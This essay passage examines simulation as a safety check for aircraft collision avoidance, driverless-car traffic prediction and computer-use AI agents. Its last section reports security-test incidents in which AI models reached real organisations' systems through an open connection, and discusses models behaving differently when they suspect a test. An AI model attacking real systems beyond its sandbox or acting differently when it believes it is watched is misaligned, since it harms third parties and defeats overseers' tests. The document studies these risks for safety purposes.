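Near-collisions are too rare to measure directly, so most of the evidence for ACAS X comes from simulation. Engineers fitted a statistical model of close encounters to nine months of radar recordings from much of the continental United States. They use the model to generate millions of encounters with realistic speeds, altitudes and turns. To estimate very small risks, they generate dangerous encounters more often than they really occur, then correct the estimate for the higher frequency.

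In the first results, from 2012, the risk of a near-collision was 47% lower with ACAS X than with TCAS, and there were 40% fewer alerts. But when two aircraft approached parallel runways, ACAS X gave 38% more alerts than TCAS, because the model used to compute the table didn't include such approaches. The calculation was correct for the model, so only tests on encounters the model left out could reveal the fault.

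EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, later evaluated the airliner version. Its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares that version with TCAS in encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, or about 400 years of worldwide jet traffic at today's level. Such a large test is possible because the simulation covers only the minute or so around each close approach.

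When all pilots followed the advice, ACAS X was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS, a smaller gain than in the designers' early results. When one pilot ignored the advice, as happened at Überlingen, ACAS X was about 47% safer. It also gave about 60% fewer commands to climb, descend or level off. TCAS remained slightly more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a system.

EUROCONTROL recommended acceptance but asked for monitoring in service, because future traffic may contain risks that are missing from the recorded data. More hours of simulation wouldn't reveal those risks.

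Flight tests provide a check from outside the simulations. Katz and colleagues report that the developers flew 279 scripted encounters and then tested the system for nine months on flights across the United States. The scripted encounters were too few to measure small risks, but the developers used the recordings to correct the simulators and learn how pilots reacted to the alerts. The nine-month test led to further changes.

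*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that RTCA, the American body that sets standards for aircraft electronics, accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018. But airliners must still carry TCAS, so the long accident record is for TCAS. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., in the first mid-air collision involving a jet airliner anywhere in nine years. TCAS protects only the aircraft and situations it was designed for, and Katz and colleagues write that it performed as intended and that the accident shows the need for ACAS Xr.

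### Predicting traffic

A busy street has too many variables for a table like the one ACAS X uses, so driving software has to simulate while the car is moving. It predicts the next few seconds, chooses a path, and repeats this with new measurements a fraction of a second later.

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition run by the driverless taxi company Waymo, tests how realistic such predictions are. Each program has to simulate up to 128 road users for eight seconds and produce 32 possible futures for each scene, according to *ECoSim* (2026). Eight seconds is long enough for the car in the earlier braking example to stop on a dry road, but not on a wet one, where it needs ten seconds.

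Sampling 32 futures avoids having to search every combination of actions, which would be impossible. If each of 128 road users could only brake, hold its speed or accelerate, there would be about 10^61 combinations at a single step. But 32 futures without a crash are far too few to rule out small risks, as are the 30 safe traces in the Atari audit, so a car also needs safety margins and a backup policy.

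*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes how the challenge scores realism. The organisers use the simulated futures to calculate how likely the simulator was to produce the recorded traffic, separately for features such as speed, distance to other road users and position on the road. They then combine the results into a score between 0 and 1, giving collisions extra weight. The score isn't the share of predictions that came true.

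| Simulator | How its road users choose their movements | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO | Hand-written rules | 0.653 |
| Self-play | Learned by driving among copies of itself | 0.68 |
| Self-play with some human data | The same, but trained to stay close to human driving | 0.725 |
| CNeVA | Learned from recorded traffic | 0.7145 |
| SMART | Learned from 52 days of human driving | 0.755 |

The SUMO score comes from *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) and the CNeVA score from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026). *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) gives the other three. The organisers change the scoring every year, so small differences in score between papers mean little. The 2025 edition, for example, added a measure for running red lights, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic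 Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025).

SMART scored highest for realism of the three models in its paper, even though another model had fewer collisions. A safety check depends heavily on an accurate collision rate. If simulated drivers crash too often, the car using the check will brake for dangers that don't exist, and if they avoid every crash, it will rely on other people to get out of its way.

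CNeVA's errors in position are still large. Even in the simulated future closest to the recorded one, road users were on average 1.80 metres from where they had really been, which is about the width of a car. The developers could pick that future only because they had the recording, and a car in traffic has no way to identify its best prediction in advance. They attribute much of the gap between CNeVA and the leading models to errors that accumulate over the eight-second simulation.

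Recorded traffic also can't fully test a simulator that a car uses to compare its options, because it only shows how other drivers reacted to what one car actually did. If the car is considering a sudden lane change that nobody made, the recording can't show how the driver behind would have responded. Developers can predict what other road users will do once and reuse the prediction for every option, which saves computation but assumes that nobody reacts to the car's choice. Or they can simulate each option separately and rely on simulated reactions that they have less data to check.

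Companies that develop driverless cars also test their software in private simulators. The number of simulated kilometres doesn't show how closely a company's simulated traffic resembles real traffic. Outsiders can judge this only if the company publishes comparisons with recorded driving, as the challenge requires. Even then, the scores measure typical behaviour over a few seconds, and most of the risk may lie in behaviour that the recordings hardly contain.

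### Copying a computer

Software agents are programs in which a language model operates a computer, for example by clicking on web pages or typing commands. They come closer to having an emulator than aircraft or cars do, because an agent can work inside a virtual machine, a program that imitates a whole computer. The agent's operator can save the virtual machine's memory, disk and processor state and restore them later, just as an Atari shield saves the state of a game.

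Suppose an agent trying to free up disk space proposes deleting a folder. A shield can save the machine's state, let the command run, check whether any important files have disappeared, and then restore the saved state. Because this trial runs the same programs on the same files, the check needs no model of how the computer works. The result can still differ from the real run if timing or random numbers affect it.

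Restoring a virtual machine can't undo everything the agent does over the network, because the operator can't save or restore other people's computers. If the agent sends an email during the simulation, restoring the machine removes the message from the agent's outbox but not from the recipient's inbox. If the agent buys something, the restored machine has no record of the order, but the shop has already taken the payment. If the shield then approves the purchase, the agent will place and pay for the same order again.

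The shield could hold back all outgoing messages until it has approved them. It could then simulate everything up to the first message, but not what follows, because that depends on the reply. Looking further ahead requires a stand-in for the outside world, such as a test version of the shop or a language model that simulates the shop's website. Either one can differ from the real shop, so the check again has a sim-to-real gap.

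### Searching on websites

Researchers have mostly tested search for software agents on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of websites that they host and can reset. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) describes an early method, tested on these tasks and on 910 others that also require looking at pictures. At each page, the program gets 20 suggestions for the next action from a language model. It tries promising ones, and a language model that can read screenshots estimates how close each resulting page is to completing the task. The search continues from the page with the best estimate.

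If all 20 suggestions differed, a complete search five steps ahead would mean loading about 3.4 million pages, which would take 78 days at two seconds a page. The estimates let the program ignore nearly all of them. Going back is also slow, because without a saved copy of the website, an agent may have to return to the start and repeat the first four clicks to try a different fifth one.

*WebOperator* (2025) presents a later method, designed more around the type of action and safe backtracking. It completed 54.6% of the WebArena tasks when limited to 20 search steps and 42.7% when limited to ten. Two earlier search methods completed 35.8% and 37.2%. All three methods used GPT-4o, so the comparison shows the benefit of better search. But GPT-4o is an OpenAI model from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

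These percentages count completed tasks, not prevented accidents. The method also carries out the actions it evaluates. Trying the "buy" button is harmless on a test copy of a shop, but on the real website it would place an order. A search for the safest action could therefore cause the accident it was meant to prevent, unless the agent recognises such buttons and stops before pressing them.

Simpler methods can also compete with search. *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (2025) gives an agent notes from its earlier attempts on the same websites. This agent completed more of the tasks with pictures than the 2024 search method did, using the same language model and far less computation. Knowing a website reduces the agent's need to try things out, but it doesn't help with a dangerous button the agent has never pressed.

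### Predicting the result of a click

An agent can avoid the problem of irreversible actions by predicting their results instead of carrying them out. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), a planner called WebDreamer asks a language model what would probably happen after each possible action and chooses the action with the most promising predicted result. The language model serves as a learned simulator, although nobody trained it specifically for this.

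WebDreamer did better than agents that act without planning on three sets of tasks. It was competitive with tree search and four to five times more efficient. According to the WebDreamer paper, tree search is often impractical on real websites because of its cost and the difficulty of going back to an earlier state. The paper also introduces Dreamer-7B, a smaller model trained on 3.1 million examples of web interactions. It performed about as well as GPT-4o, and better after further training on the websites in question.

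As with video models, choosing a good option requires less accuracy than ruling out a harmful one. A safety check depends on predicting whether clicking "continue" opens a confirmation page or completes the purchase, which varies between websites. Errors also add up over several clicks. If each prediction has a 90% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that five in a row are all correct is only 59%. An agent can limit the damage by predicting only one step ahead, acting if the step is easy to undo, and asking a person first if it isn't.

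### When the copy is open or the agent notices it

A test copy may be less isolated than its operators believe. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that some of its AI models reached the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. Such a leak is especially dangerous for a lookahead check, which uses the copy to try out actions that may be harmful.

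The agent may also behave differently in a copy than in the real system. In the incidents Anthropic describes, the models mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise, and one model stopped its attack when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated cases, but the cases show how a model's actions can depend on whether it believes the consequences are real. An agent might take more risks in a copy because it expects no real harm, or fewer because it suspects a test.

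An Atari agent can't tell the simulation from the game, because the emulator shows it the same screens in both. A closed copy of a computer has to differ from the original somewhere, since its emails aren't delivered and its payments are fake. Connecting the copy to the outside world removes that difference, but then the simulated actions can cause real harm. A shield can choose the simulated actions itself instead of relying on the agent's behaviour in the copy, but then the search becomes exponential again.
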